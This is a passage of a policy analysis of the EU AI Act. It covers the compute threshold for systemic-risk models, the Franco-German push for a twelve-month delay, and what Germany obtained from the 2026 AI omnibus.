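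It is less clear what a developer has to prove. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for a model to count as posing systemic risk, because the Act separately defines that risk by its effects on the EU market, health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible and uncertain legal category. On that view, new criteria would remove the uncertainty only if they also clarified which risks count.

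The Commission must update the threshold by delegated act when technical progress makes this necessary. It can also add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, and it can revise Annex XIII under Article 52. The Commission could therefore have met much of Berlin's request without a new law, though abolishing the compute presumption altogether would have required one.

### A worked example

The usual estimate of training compute for a language model is:

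operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that developers split text into. For each parameter and token, the computer performs about two operations to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.

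| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1.2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The models with 70 billion and 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, resemble two versions of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. Meta says the larger version, with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which is close to the estimate.

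A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the formula should include only those. The formula covers only the main training run, but recital 111 of the Act also counts the computation used for other work that improves the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. A model just below the threshold on the simple estimate may exceed it once this computation is added.

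### Why legislators chose computing power

A developer has to plan its computing budget before training, so it can tell early whether a model will cross the compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as an indirect but objective measure of risk that lets authorities intervene early. It rejects evaluations as the main threshold because they cannot cover every risk an advanced model may pose.

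The compute threshold also limited the number of companies affected. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, put the cost of training a model at the threshold at tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies developed such models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly argues that compute thresholds in general spare smaller developers the regulatory burden, because few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and they do so only once or twice a year.

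The AI Office can easily check whether a compute figure is plausible by comparing it with the model's size and training data, but the developer supplies those figures too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this reliance on self-reporting as a weakness common to compute rules in several jurisdictions. It also questions whether the EU threshold separates high-risk from lower-risk models, and whether it will continue to do so as the technology advances.

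### What the threshold misses

Training compute measures the number of operations used to train a model, not its capabilities. Better training methods or data let developers reach the same capabilities with fewer operations, so a capable model can stay below the compute threshold.

Distillation is one way to achieve this. A developer trains a smaller model on a large model's output, and the smaller model acquires some of the large one's abilities with much less computation. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model writes one trillion tokens of training text. At about two operations per parameter per token, this takes 8 × 10^23 operations. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on five trillion tokens, including that text, takes another 9 × 10^23. The total is 1.7 × 10^24, about a sixth of the threshold. This excludes the large model's own training, which might have taken 3.6 × 10^25.

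The Commission's guidelines address part of this problem. Smaller variants of a general-purpose model also count as general-purpose, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). But general-purpose status alone brings only the basic duties, not those for systemic risk.

The threshold also leaves out computing power that a model uses after release, as *Beyond Training* (2026) notes. Many models can reason at length before answering, which often improves the result. A 70-billion-parameter model uses roughly 100 times as many operations to produce 100,000 tokens of reasoning as to produce 1,000, but its training compute stays the same. Besides longer reasoning, the paper lists three techniques, described by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier capabilities below a training threshold: fine-tuning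 a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a model.

It is also unclear how the rules apply to specialised models such as ESM3, which works with proteins and took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it, partly because of its type of input and output. The Commission would first have to treat ESM3 as general-purpose, which is disputable because the guidelines' usual test requires a model to generate language, images or video.

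The threshold also covers models that are no longer exceptional. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but the threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. Many developers could argue that their models were well behind the frontier, but the Commission would have to decide each case separately.

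### What "beyond compute" could mean

One option is to classify models by testing what they can do. This would add models to the systemic-risk category that perform like the most advanced ones despite using little training compute, including some distilled models. It would remove large models that newer ones have overtaken, probably including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. It would also come closest to the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities.

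The drawback is that a developer cannot know the final test results before training the model, although it may need to prepare its safety measures earlier. Results also depend on how hard the testers try to get the best performance out of the model, and a developer that wants to avoid the extra duties has little reason to try hard. The AI Office would need its own testers to check the results, including for models below the present threshold. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

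Another possibility is to count users. This would add smaller models that many companies rely on, such as a cheap language model inside popular office software, where a fault could affect thousands of firms at once. If a user count replaced the compute test, it would exempt powerful models with few customers. That would be a mistake for the gravest risks, since a single user could misuse a model to help develop a biological weapon. User numbers are also unknown before release, and nobody can count them reliably for a model that anyone can download and run.

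Raising the threshold would be the simplest change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a recommendation to raise it from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, the figure in a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force. Every model between those figures that is covered only because of the presumption, such as the 400-billion-parameter model in the table, would no longer count as posing systemic risk. The change would not bring any new models under the rules, so it would not address distillation or reasoning at run time.

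A higher threshold would not fit Berlin's reported wording because it would still measure only computing power. Capability tests and user numbers would fit, and both are already among the Annex XIII criteria. The most practical version would keep the compute threshold as an early warning and use capability tests to decide doubtful cases above or below it. Developers would still know in advance when to expect scrutiny, and the AI Office would not have to test every model.

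### What it would mean for German companies

No German developer is publicly known to be near the threshold. Aleph Alpha's Pharia models, released in 2024, have about seven billion parameters. A model of that size would need almost 240 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations, about 16 times as many as the 70-billion-parameter model in the first row of the table was trained on. Black Forest Labs makes image generators, which generally need far less computing power than the largest language models.

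The French developer Mistral had more at stake, because its 2024 model Large 2 has 123 billion parameters and would have passed the compute threshold if trained on about 13.6 trillion tokens. Raising the threshold would therefore have helped American, Chinese and perhaps French developers more than German ones. A test based on capabilities or number of users could even have covered a German model that the compute presumption leaves out.

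German companies that build on other firms' models have a different interest. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation rules unless their models pose systemic risk. If the EU raised the threshold to 10^26 operations, a German software firm using an open model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations could lose its right to documentation from the developer, which could mean more work for the firm.

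### When a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider

A German manufacturer is more likely to adapt an existing model than to train one from scratch, so the one-third rule in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines affects it more directly than the systemic-risk threshold. If the manufacturer cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP if that model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

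For the 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third of the original training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 operations. A machine builder that fully retrains the model on one billion tokens from its repair manuals uses about 4.2 × 10^20, or one five-thousandth of that. It would need about five trillion tokens to reach the limit. Even then, according to the European Commission, it would have to document only its own changes and the new training data.

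The guidelines are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently. Compute is also an imperfect measure of a modification's risk, because removing the safeguards from an openly available model can take so little computing power that whoever does it stays far below the limit. Revising the systemic-risk criteria would not by itself change this, because the rule on modifications is a separate part of the guidelines.

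### The threshold after the omnibus

The omnibus that the Commission presented in November 2025 left the threshold unchanged. According to Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, the technology lobby group CCIA complained that the proposal had missed the chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold". Raising it would have removed some models from the systemic-risk category and added none. Berlin's reported request was less specific and could have led to models being added as well as removed.

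Despite the omission, the Commission can still update the threshold through a delegated act. Experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, but by April 2026 it had made no commitment, according to Bertuzzi. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold in spring 2026 as "currently under review".

Germany had not withdrawn its request. In comments on the omnibus that the European Union circulated in March 2026, Germany referred back to its October paper. In April, the government did not mention the threshold when it told the Bundesrat what it had sought in the negotiations. But it was responding to the Bundesrat's own list of points, so the omission does not show that it had changed its position.

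The amending law also left the figure unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the provision as of 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25 operations and marks no amendment.

In September 2026, *Beyond Training* still listed the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations as in force. As of early December, no delegated act is known to have changed it. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must therefore notify the Commission and either accept the extra duties or show why the model should not be classed as posing systemic risk.

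## The Franco-German call for a twelve-month delay, August to November 2025

In August 2025 France and Germany promised the Commission a joint proposal for simpler EU rules on AI. On 18 November, at a summit in Berlin, they asked for a twelve-month delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Commission presented its own proposal the next day, and a leaked draft of it had already contained a longer delay than they requested.

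### The promise made in Toulon

Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz chaired the 25th Franco-German ministerial council in Toulon on 29 August 2025, where the two governments adopted an economic agenda with a chapter on "digital sovereignty", meaning Europe's ability to shape and rely on its own digital infrastructure. They promised a joint proposal to simplify EU law, particularly on AI, cybersecurity and data. According to the German Federal Government's *Deutsch-französische Wirtschaftsagenda* (2025), the proposal would include a joint position "zur allgemeinen Anwendung der KI-Verordnung" (on the general application of the AI Act).

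That phrase does not mention a delay, so France had not yet agreed in writing to postpone anything. The phrase may refer to 2 August 2026, when most of the Act was due to start applying, or to how the Act works in practice. It is unlikely to mean the rules on general-purpose models, which had begun to apply four weeks earlier and for which German legal texts use a different term.

The agenda also included a broader call to simplify all EU law. Both governments supported a new category for companies with 250 to 1,000 employees, which would face simpler rules. Many German manufacturers are that size, which makes them too large for the relief EU law gives small and medium-sized firms.

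The timing was awkward because President Trump had threatened that same week to punish countries that regulate and tax digital services. Merz replied that "we are not going to accept threats", according to Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference*, and said that if Europeans improved their rules, they would do so in their own interest. The AI Act tested that position, since Washington had reportedly asked Brussels to stop enforcing it and Berlin wanted part of it delayed for its own reasons.

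### The joint demand in Berlin

Germany sent Brussels its own list of requests in October, including a one-year delay to the high-risk rules. Agence Europe's *Paris and Berlin want to work together* reported that shortly before the summit, France and Germany still had major differences on digital law but planned to present a common position on a postponement. heise online's *European Digital Summit* reported that they had largely coordinated the requests they sent to the Commission.

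On the morning of the summit, Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, announced that both governments supported a one-year delay of the regime for high-risk systems (Brandstätter, 2025, *12-month delay for EU AI Act’s high-risk regime*). She argued that the Act came with "too many uncertainties", which were slowing innovation while the United States and China led the race.

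Macron repeated the request in his speech, saying "we ask for a 12-month postponement of compliance for high-risk AI systems". He wanted Europe to use the time to speed up its innovation agenda, according to Collymore's *Macron and Merz are calling for a 12-month delay*. A statement from Berlin after the summit was less precise, calling for a "simple, innovation-friendly and competitive EU regulatory framework" and a twelve-month postponement for parts of the AI law, according to The Express Tribune's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'*.

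Merz's quoted remarks were more general. SpaceDaily's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (2025) quotes him asking for "a radical simplification of our regulatory practices". In the German Federal Government's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* (2025), he says unnecessary digital regulation must not hinder Europe's innovative strength. He welcomed the postponement but left Macron and the ministers to argue for it.

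Wildberger also backed a delay, and said that "the world is moving so fast that we have to continuously rework the rules". In June his argument had been that the technical standards were late. That reason is narrower and implies an end point, because companies can start work once the standards exist. Competition with the United States and China has no such end point and would be just as good a reason for another delay in 2027. Continuous reworking also conflicts with Le Hénanff's complaint about uncertainty, because a company that designs a product over several years gains little certainty from a law that legislators keep changing.

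### Which rules the demand covered

heise online's *Sovereignty Summit* described the postponement as one of the high-risk rules "for large language models". This mixes the Act's two sets of rules, since both Macron and Le Hénanff spoke of high-risk systems.

The mistake may have arisen because a firm can build a high-risk system, such as a tool for ranking job applicants, on a language model bought from another company. The delay would have given the firm another year to comply, but not the company that trained the model.

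Blankertz (2025), in *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage*, wrote of a twelve-month delay "of the AI Act", which is too broad for the same reason. Blankertz also reports that the two governments wanted Europe to have a world-leading environment for developing frontier AI, the most capable models. Any company that developed such a model there would probably have to meet the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Yet accounts of the joint demand include neither a request for relief from those duties nor Germany's October request to revise the criteria for systemic risk.

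### Wildberger's case for building first

Wildberger told the summit that he preferred to learn from mistakes and that Europe should not try to rule out all risks beforehand, according to *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025). "Let's first build the products," he said, and then take very seriously whether they are safe and whether the right processes are in place.

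The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to do much of the work, such as assessing risks and checking training data, before selling those systems. Under Wildberger's approach, a firm with recruitment software, for example, would launch it first, then observe how it performs and correct what goes wrong.

This view has some merit. Some faults appear only in use, for instance when busy staff stop questioning the software's recommendations. Work done before the sale also costs money even if the product finds no customers, which is common for start-ups. And people who write rules early can misjudge what will matter, as the Commission did when it left general-purpose models out of its 2021 draft.

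But mistakes can be corrected only if somebody notices them. People notice when a lift fails, but an applicant screened out by the software usually gets a standard rejection and cannot compare it with other people's. A discriminatory pattern may therefore become visible only in statistics on thousands of cases. The applicants harmed by such a mistake are also not the people who learn from it.

A system that relies on correcting problems after they occur needs supervisors and workable claims for damages, and in November 2025 both were incomplete. Germany had no authority formally in charge of the high-risk rules. The EU's revised product liability law covers software from December 2026, but it compensates only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a job applicant unfairly rejected by software. The Commission had dropped its separate proposal on AI liability earlier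 in 2025.

Wildberger also overstated the contrast with the Act. Article 9 allows some risk to remain, as long as it is acceptable. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own products, without approval from an authority. Under Article 6 of the original Act, the provider also makes the first judgement of whether a system is high-risk, although Armangau and Genovese write that a national authority would have decided this. After the sale, providers must monitor their systems and report serious incidents, and authorities can order a dangerous system off the market. The Act therefore already combines the two methods, and the disagreement is over how much a company should have to show before its first sale.

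A twelve-month delay would have postponed the duties companies must meet before selling, but not changed them, so following Wildberger's principle would require amending the requirements themselves. The delay would still have let companies work as he suggested for that year, and for longer if the cut-off date for existing systems had also moved.

### Stricter competition rules for cloud and AI

In the same joint paper, France and Germany asked for more regulation elsewhere. They wanted the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for very large platforms, to apply to cloud services, and they accused some cloud and AI companies of "predatory practices", according to heise online. They also asked the Commission, which enforces the DMA, to examine AI. These requests followed from their agreement at Toulon to work together on evaluating and updating the law.

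On the day of the summit, the Commission opened three investigations, two into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under stricter rules and one into whether the Digital Markets Act (DMA) needs additional provisions for the cloud sector. Blankertz, an economist at the anti-monopoly organisation Rebalance Now, considered this a sensible first step but doubted that even an updated DMA could reverse the market's concentration. She saw the general ban on abusing a dominant position as the more flexible tool.

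The DMA also sets rules in advance for what companies that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers" may and may not do, without requiring proof that a practice has harmed a competitor. Germany thus supported advance rules for large cloud providers, while its digital minister argued for correcting problems with AI products afterwards. The difference is defensible because gatekeepers are few and rich, and customers who have moved all their data to one provider find it hard to leave, whereas the high-risk rules also apply to small firms with no such power. But the stricter cloud rules would also mainly affect American companies, while many German manufacturers would benefit from the delay.

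The two governments weighted the two halves of this programme differently. According to heise online, Roland Lescure, the French economy minister, stressed enforcement of the DMA and of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms' responsibility for content, while Wildberger talked about smarter regulation. In the BMDS's *Summit for More Digital Sovereignty Starts in Berlin* (2025), Wildberger calls for "ambitious reforms" of the EU's digital and AI laws, and Le Hénanff calls for "targeted simplification" and for demanding positions on data protection.

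### Divided governments and a critical Parliament

CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause* reports that Sweden and the Czech Republic had spent months arguing for a later start, while Spain and the Netherlands held that a delay would weaken safeguards before they could work. The Spanish position matches what Óscar López told the other ministers in June. The evidence for the Dutch position is thinner, because CADE names no minister and quotes no document. Denmark favoured a pause.

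Some of the reported opposition to the wider omnibus package concerns laws other than the AI Act. Stieffatre reported in *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework* that Slovenia, Estonia and Austria saw no need to amend the EU's data protection law further, but this does not show how they viewed a later date for high-risk AI.

Digital ministers from 23 member states were expected in Berlin, but the summit did not produce a common European demand for the delay. In December, France and Germany reported on the summit to the other governments, listing commitments on simplification, competition in digital markets, sensitive data and frontier AI. The Council of the European Union's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), which contains their note, does not mention the twelve-month delay. The Commission had made its proposal by then, so there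 was less reason to repeat the request.

In the European Parliament, members from The Left and the liberal group Renew signalled that they would vote against the Commission's plan. Some members, who asked not to be named because the plan was not yet official, told Armangau and Genovese they feared it would open a "pandora's box", increase risks for consumers and ultimately benefit large American technology companies. Others thought some flexibility was needed to avoid holding European companies back, according to Collymore, while opponents worried about Parliament's credibility and expected a delay to attract more lobbying.

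The objection about American companies is partly right about the delay. The Act applies to anyone who sells a high-risk system in the EU, so an American supplier of recruitment software would have gained the same extra year as a German one. But the largest American model developers would still have had to meet their duties for general-purpose models.

Blankertz criticised how the summit arrived at its message. Civil society groups had only two short contributions, at the end of one panel, and there was no room for disagreement. As a result, no one who might be harmed by a faulty AI system replied on stage to Macron's statement that "we have to innovate before regulating".

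### What French support added

France had about 15% of the EU's population, and together with Germany it had about half the population share that a qualified majority requires. The two countries could not pass a postponement alone, but France's support made a majority much easier to find. Spain and the Netherlands, with about 15% between them, would have needed at least two more states, including some large ones, to block it.

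France and Germany could easily have formed a blocking minority with two partners, but it would have been of little use, because the original date of August 2026 would stand if the Council rejected an amending law. They needed a majority before that date, whereas opponents could win either by blocking the law or by dragging out the negotiations. French support was valuable to Germany because it helped build that majority and because France might otherwise have led the resistance. Stieffatre describes Germany as leading and bringing France along.

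Whether the joint demand changed the Commission's proposal is less clear. On 10 November, Table.Media reported that the draft omnibus would merge data laws but not shift the AI rules. A draft leaked before the summit postponed the high-risk rules for sensitive uses from August 2026 to December 2027, sixteen months instead of the twelve France and Germany requested. The public appeal on 18 November therefore cannot have put the delay into the text.

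The two governments could have influenced the Commission earlier, through the requests they sent to Brussels before the summit. But Denmark, the Czech Republic and industry associations had also been pressing for more time, and the Commission cited the missing standards as its reason. The change between the two drafts may also be smaller than it looks, because the Commission was preparing separate proposals for data law and AI, and a draft of the data proposal might not have included the changes planned for the AI proposal.

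## The AI omnibus and what Berlin obtained

The Commission presented its AI omnibus on 19 November 2025, one day after the Berlin summit. It proposed delaying the high-risk rules and left the duties for general-purpose models in force. Parliament and the Council rewrote large parts of the text before it became law in July 2026. The final high-risk delay was at least as long as the one Berlin had requested, and machine builders got more relief than the Commission had offered. But the law kept the fundamental rights impact assessment and the existing criteria for systemic risk.

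### What the Commission proposed

The Commission wanted the start of the high-risk duties to depend on whether companies had the means to comply, such as harmonised standards, common specifications or guidelines. Once it decided that these were available, providers of systems for sensitive uses (Annex III) would have had six months to comply, and providers of AI in regulated products (Annex I) twelve. Without such a decision, the duties would have begun on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, as a Council of the EU working document of March 2026 shows.

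This plan matched Karsten Wildberger's argument about late standards more closely than Berlin's own request for a fixed one-year delay did, but it made it harder for companies to plan. If the standards had arrived in December 2026, the earliest date Bitkom thought likely, and the Commission had confirmed them in January 2027, the Annex III duties would have begun in July 2027 and the Annex I duties in January 2028. Both dates are earlier than Germany had requested, and a firm selling recruitment software would have learned its deadline only six months ahead.

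The Commission proposed opening the simplified quality management system, then reserved for microenterprises, to all small and medium-sized companies. It also wanted to extend some of the existing privileges to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown that category but have fewer than 750 employees. The Commission said they would get simpler technical documentation and more lenient treatment when authorities set fines. France and Germany had called for a similar category at Toulon in August 2025, but the Commission had already defined small mid-caps in a recommendation that May.

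From 2 August 2026, providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The Commission also proposed giving providers six extra months for systems already on the market by then. The marking duty applies to finished systems, such as an online image generator, and is separate from the duties for general-purpose models.

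The Commission also wanted the AI Office to be the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within very large online platforms and search engines. A developer that sells a chatbot based on its own language model would deal with one authority in Brussels, while a German software firm that builds on another company's model would stay under national supervision. The Commission estimated that its new tasks would require 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff.

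The Commission estimated that the whole proposal could save roughly €297 million to €433 million. It did no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. That reasoning is hard to accept for the timetable, since a fixed date, a shorter delay and common specifications in place of the missing standards were all real alternatives, and each would have affected companies and the public differently.

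### No pause for general-purpose models

In the same proposal, the Commission listed the duties for general-purpose models among the parts of the Act that already applied and did not suggest suspending them. The internet industry association eco wanted the EU to extend the pause to these models explicitly. It argued that many models can be both independent products and components of high-risk applications, so separate timetables created legal uncertainty and discouraged investment.

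The omnibus widened the gap between the Act's separate timetables. The Annex III duties were originally due to begin 12 months after the general-purpose duties, but now begin 28 months after them. For the Annex I duties, the gap grew from 24 months to 36.

The wider gap mostly helps companies that build on a purchased model, because their suppliers must provide information about the model well before the companies' own high-risk duties begin. Model developers have more reason to complain, since they must comply before some of their customers do. There is no evidence that the federal government took up eco's demand.

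The final law did not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the classification rules and the providers' duties, or their start date of 2 August 2025. Two changes elsewhere affect developers of general-purpose models, according to the European Union's final text.

Under one change, the Commission can no longer use an implementing act to make the code of practice generally valid across the EU, so the code stays voluntary. Member states also lose the vote they would have had on such an act.

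The other change affects companies that supply a model for use in a high-risk system. Article 25 already required suppliers of components and tools to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and help they would give. Legislators added AI models to the list and made breaches punishable by fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. From December 2027, a German firm that builds recruitment software on a purchased language model can insist on such an agreement. The change addresses a problem that interviewees described to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's researchers in 2025.

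### Berlin's bargaining

Germany sent the other governments written comments on the omnibus on 16 January 2026 and again in February. More than three months after the Commission's proposal, the German delegation still called its views preliminary because it was examining the text.

The federal states had already pressed for more. On 19 December 2025 the Bundesrat adopted a resolution entitled "KI-Regulierung der EU auf den Prüfstand stellen!" (roughly, "Put the EU's AI regulation to the test!"). The resolution is a political request and does not bind the federal government. Seven Bundesrat committees then prepared recommendations on the Commission's proposal for the session of 27 March 2026 (Bundesrat, *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse*, 2026).

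Thomas Jarzombek, parliamentary state secretary at the digital ministry, sent the federal government's reply to the December resolution on 21 April 2026, sixteen days before negotiators reached a deal. The government wrote that it considered the omnibus very important and urgent, and that it had consistently urged the Brussels institutions to be more ambitious in making companies competitive.

Germany's main concern was double regulation of industry. It had asked for clearer and simpler rules in heavily regulated sectors and warned against overlapping or inconsistent duties. It singled out German industrial companies that develop AI for their own sectors. It also wanted the Act to fit better with data protection law, the rules on digital resilience in finance, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected products.

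Berlin had also proposed clearer wording for central terms, including "provider", and had argued for clarifying some of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and deleting others. It did not name these uses in its reply, so it is unclear whether it meant minor cases or areas such as recruitment and credit. The final law changed neither Annex III nor the definition of a provider.

Berlin also wanted effective exceptions for security authorities from the AI Office's central supervision. Police and border authorities hold sensitive information, so a government has an interest in having national bodies inspect their systems. But this request protected the state's own control and had little to do with competitiveness, since most companies would have gained nothing from it.

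At the Hannover Messe trade fair that month, Friedrich Merz called for looser rules for industrial AI. The Act has no category by that name, and the term could mean AI in a machine that a manufacturer sells, AI that plans production in its factory, or AI that it uses to choose staff. Production planning usually falls outside the high-risk rules, and choosing staff comes under Annex III. Looser rules for machines and other regulated products would require changing how the Act treats Annex I, the point on which the negotiations were stuck.

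### The agreement of 7 May 2026

Parliament and the Council had hoped for a deal in late April, but disagreement over the Annex I products delayed it, according to a briefing on the legal information site Mondaq. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* reports that they reached a provisional agreement on 7 May after nine hours of talks in the third negotiating round.

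Parliament adopted the text on 16 June. The Council followed on 29 June at a meeting of employment and health ministers in Luxembourg, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

#### Fixed dates and existing systems

The legislators dropped the Commission's proposal to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards, and turned its two latest possible start dates into fixed ones. In their February comments, Denmark had welcomed definite deadlines, and Ireland had called predictable extensions essential for legal certainty. Companies can now plan, but the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. The Commission must therefore make sure guidance and other aids are ready in time.

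The cut-off date for existing systems also moved, so systems that reach the market before the new start dates are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. If one unit reaches the market in time, the exemption also covers every other unit of the same type and model. A manufacturer could sell a first unit in November 2027 and keep selling identical ones to private customers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements.

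The exemption matters more to the public than the sixteen-month delay. Software firms update their products often, so many systems will eventually lose the exemption, but a supplier that wants to keep it has a reason to avoid significant improvements.

#### Machinery and other products

Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council text that governments commented on in February amended the Machinery Regulation. The final law moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where the Act applies only indirectly. Makers of industrial robots will now find the AI requirements in the law they already follow for the rest of the machine.

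The requirements themselves should change little. The Commission must add rules on AI to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act. These rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements in areas such as risk management, data, human oversight, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

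The change therefore spares machine builders a second set of procedures, but they must still meet the substance of the AI rules, provided the Commission acts on time. If it is late, machines with high-risk AI could reach the market without meeting the AI requirements that apply to other products. The list of provisions to carry over also leaves out Article 26, which sets duties for companies that use high-risk systems. A factory that operates such a machine will instead be governed by machinery and workplace safety law.

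Medical devices, toys, lifts and boats stay in Section A. For these products, the Commission can limit individual AI Act requirements where the sector's own law already gives equal or better protection. It must adopt delegated acts on this by 2 August 2027, and Parliament or the Council can block them. The Council of the EU's press release on the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, mistakenly calls them implementing acts.

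The Commission said it was "deeply concerned" about the deadline in a statement for the Council's minutes, circulated in June. It feared the deadline would turn a continuing review into a one-time exercise and make it harder to deal with overlaps that appear later. It had a similar worry about the guidelines on how the Act and sector law interact, which are due a year before the duties for these products begin. The early date helps manufacturers, who need the guidance while they are still designing their products.

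#### Supervision by the AI Office

The AI Office became the sole supervisor of the systems the Commission had intended it to supervise, and also of systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. National authorities still supervise several areas, including regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as systems provided by law enforcement and border authorities and by financial institutions.

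The exception for security authorities covers only systems that these authorities provide themselves. A broader exception is largely unnecessary, because the AI Office's sole competence excludes users that are independent of the provider. If a German police force uses a chatbot that an American company built on its own model, the AI Office supervises the company and a German authority supervises the police. When the AI Office needs access to a public authority's data or system during an investigation, the national supervisor must assist it.

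### The October requests and their results

The German requests in the table come from reports by heise online and Bertuzzi. The results come from the Commission's proposal, the Council's working document and the final law.

| German request, October 2025 | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone the Annex III high-risk rules by one year, to August 2027 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other aids are available, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
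| Postpone the Annex I high-risk rules by one year, to August 2028 | Twelve months after such a decision, and no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Revise the systemic-risk criteria for general-purpose models | No change | No change |
| Delete the fundamental rights impact assessment | Keep it, with guidelines and a template | Kept, but organisations may refer to or reuse parts of their data protection assessment |
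| Extend the research exemption to real-world use | No wider exemption; guidelines on the existing one, and more real-world testing | No wider exemption; testing also open to Annex I products, with safeguards |
| Extend the simplified quality management rules to all small and medium-sized firms | Yes | Yes, unless the firm has partner or linked enterprises |
| Use the same definitions across EU laws | Guidelines on how the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation fit together | Clearer definition of "safety component"; machinery moved to Section B |
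| Let existing certifiers check AI in regulated products | One application and one assessment where sector law provides for them | The same, and existing certifiers may check AI for 18 months under certain conditions |

The Annex I date is the one Germany requested, and the Annex III date is four months later than Germany had asked for. Others had also pressed for a delay, so the dates do not show that Germany obtained it. Berlin's October paper may have helped, but no published source traces the dates to it.

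Germany was one of many asking for lighter duties, so the relief for small firms also can't be confidently attributed to its paper. The Commission made its proposal 27 days after Germany sent the paper, but it had been consulting small businesses since early September. It received 106 replies from them and more than 513 responses to its general call for views on simplifying digital law.

The case for German influence is stronger on machinery, but still circumstantial. Germany has a large machinery industry, the government had pressed against double regulation, and the change came late, after Berlin had asked for more ambition. But the government's reply to the Bundesrat does not mention moving machinery to Section B, and others had argued for similar changes. The BDI had called for aligning the Act with sector law in its position paper on the omnibus, and Bitkom had wanted every product in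 Section A moved to Section B.

The exception for law enforcement and border authorities also appeared after February, when the Council's draft excluded only Annex I products and critical infrastructure. Germany had asked for something similar, but other governments have the same interest in controlling how their police are supervised, so the timing alone does not show who secured the exception.

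The result on definitions is closer to a clarification than to the common terminology Berlin wanted. A component now has a "safety function" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. This rules out some doubtful cases, namely AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety. But a component whose failure would endanger people's health and safety still counts, whatever its provider intended.

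Germany's most far-reaching requests were the least successful. The fundamental rights impact assessment stayed in the final law, although the government had said Parliament was on its side. A bank or job centre can reuse parts of its data protection assessment, but it must still carry out the fundamental rights assessment. Companies gained more room for research trials, but they did not get the general research exemption that would have removed the safeguards.

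### Deregulation or simplification?

Reuters (2026) described the May agreement as "watered-down" AI rules and reported that critics thought Europe was caving in to Big Tech. On the day of the Commission's proposal, Kroet had reported that experts and members of Parliament regretted the move and objected that the EU was retreating from rules it had adopted only a year earlier. Digital rights groups, including Digitale Gesellschaft, had raised the same objection to the leaked plans.

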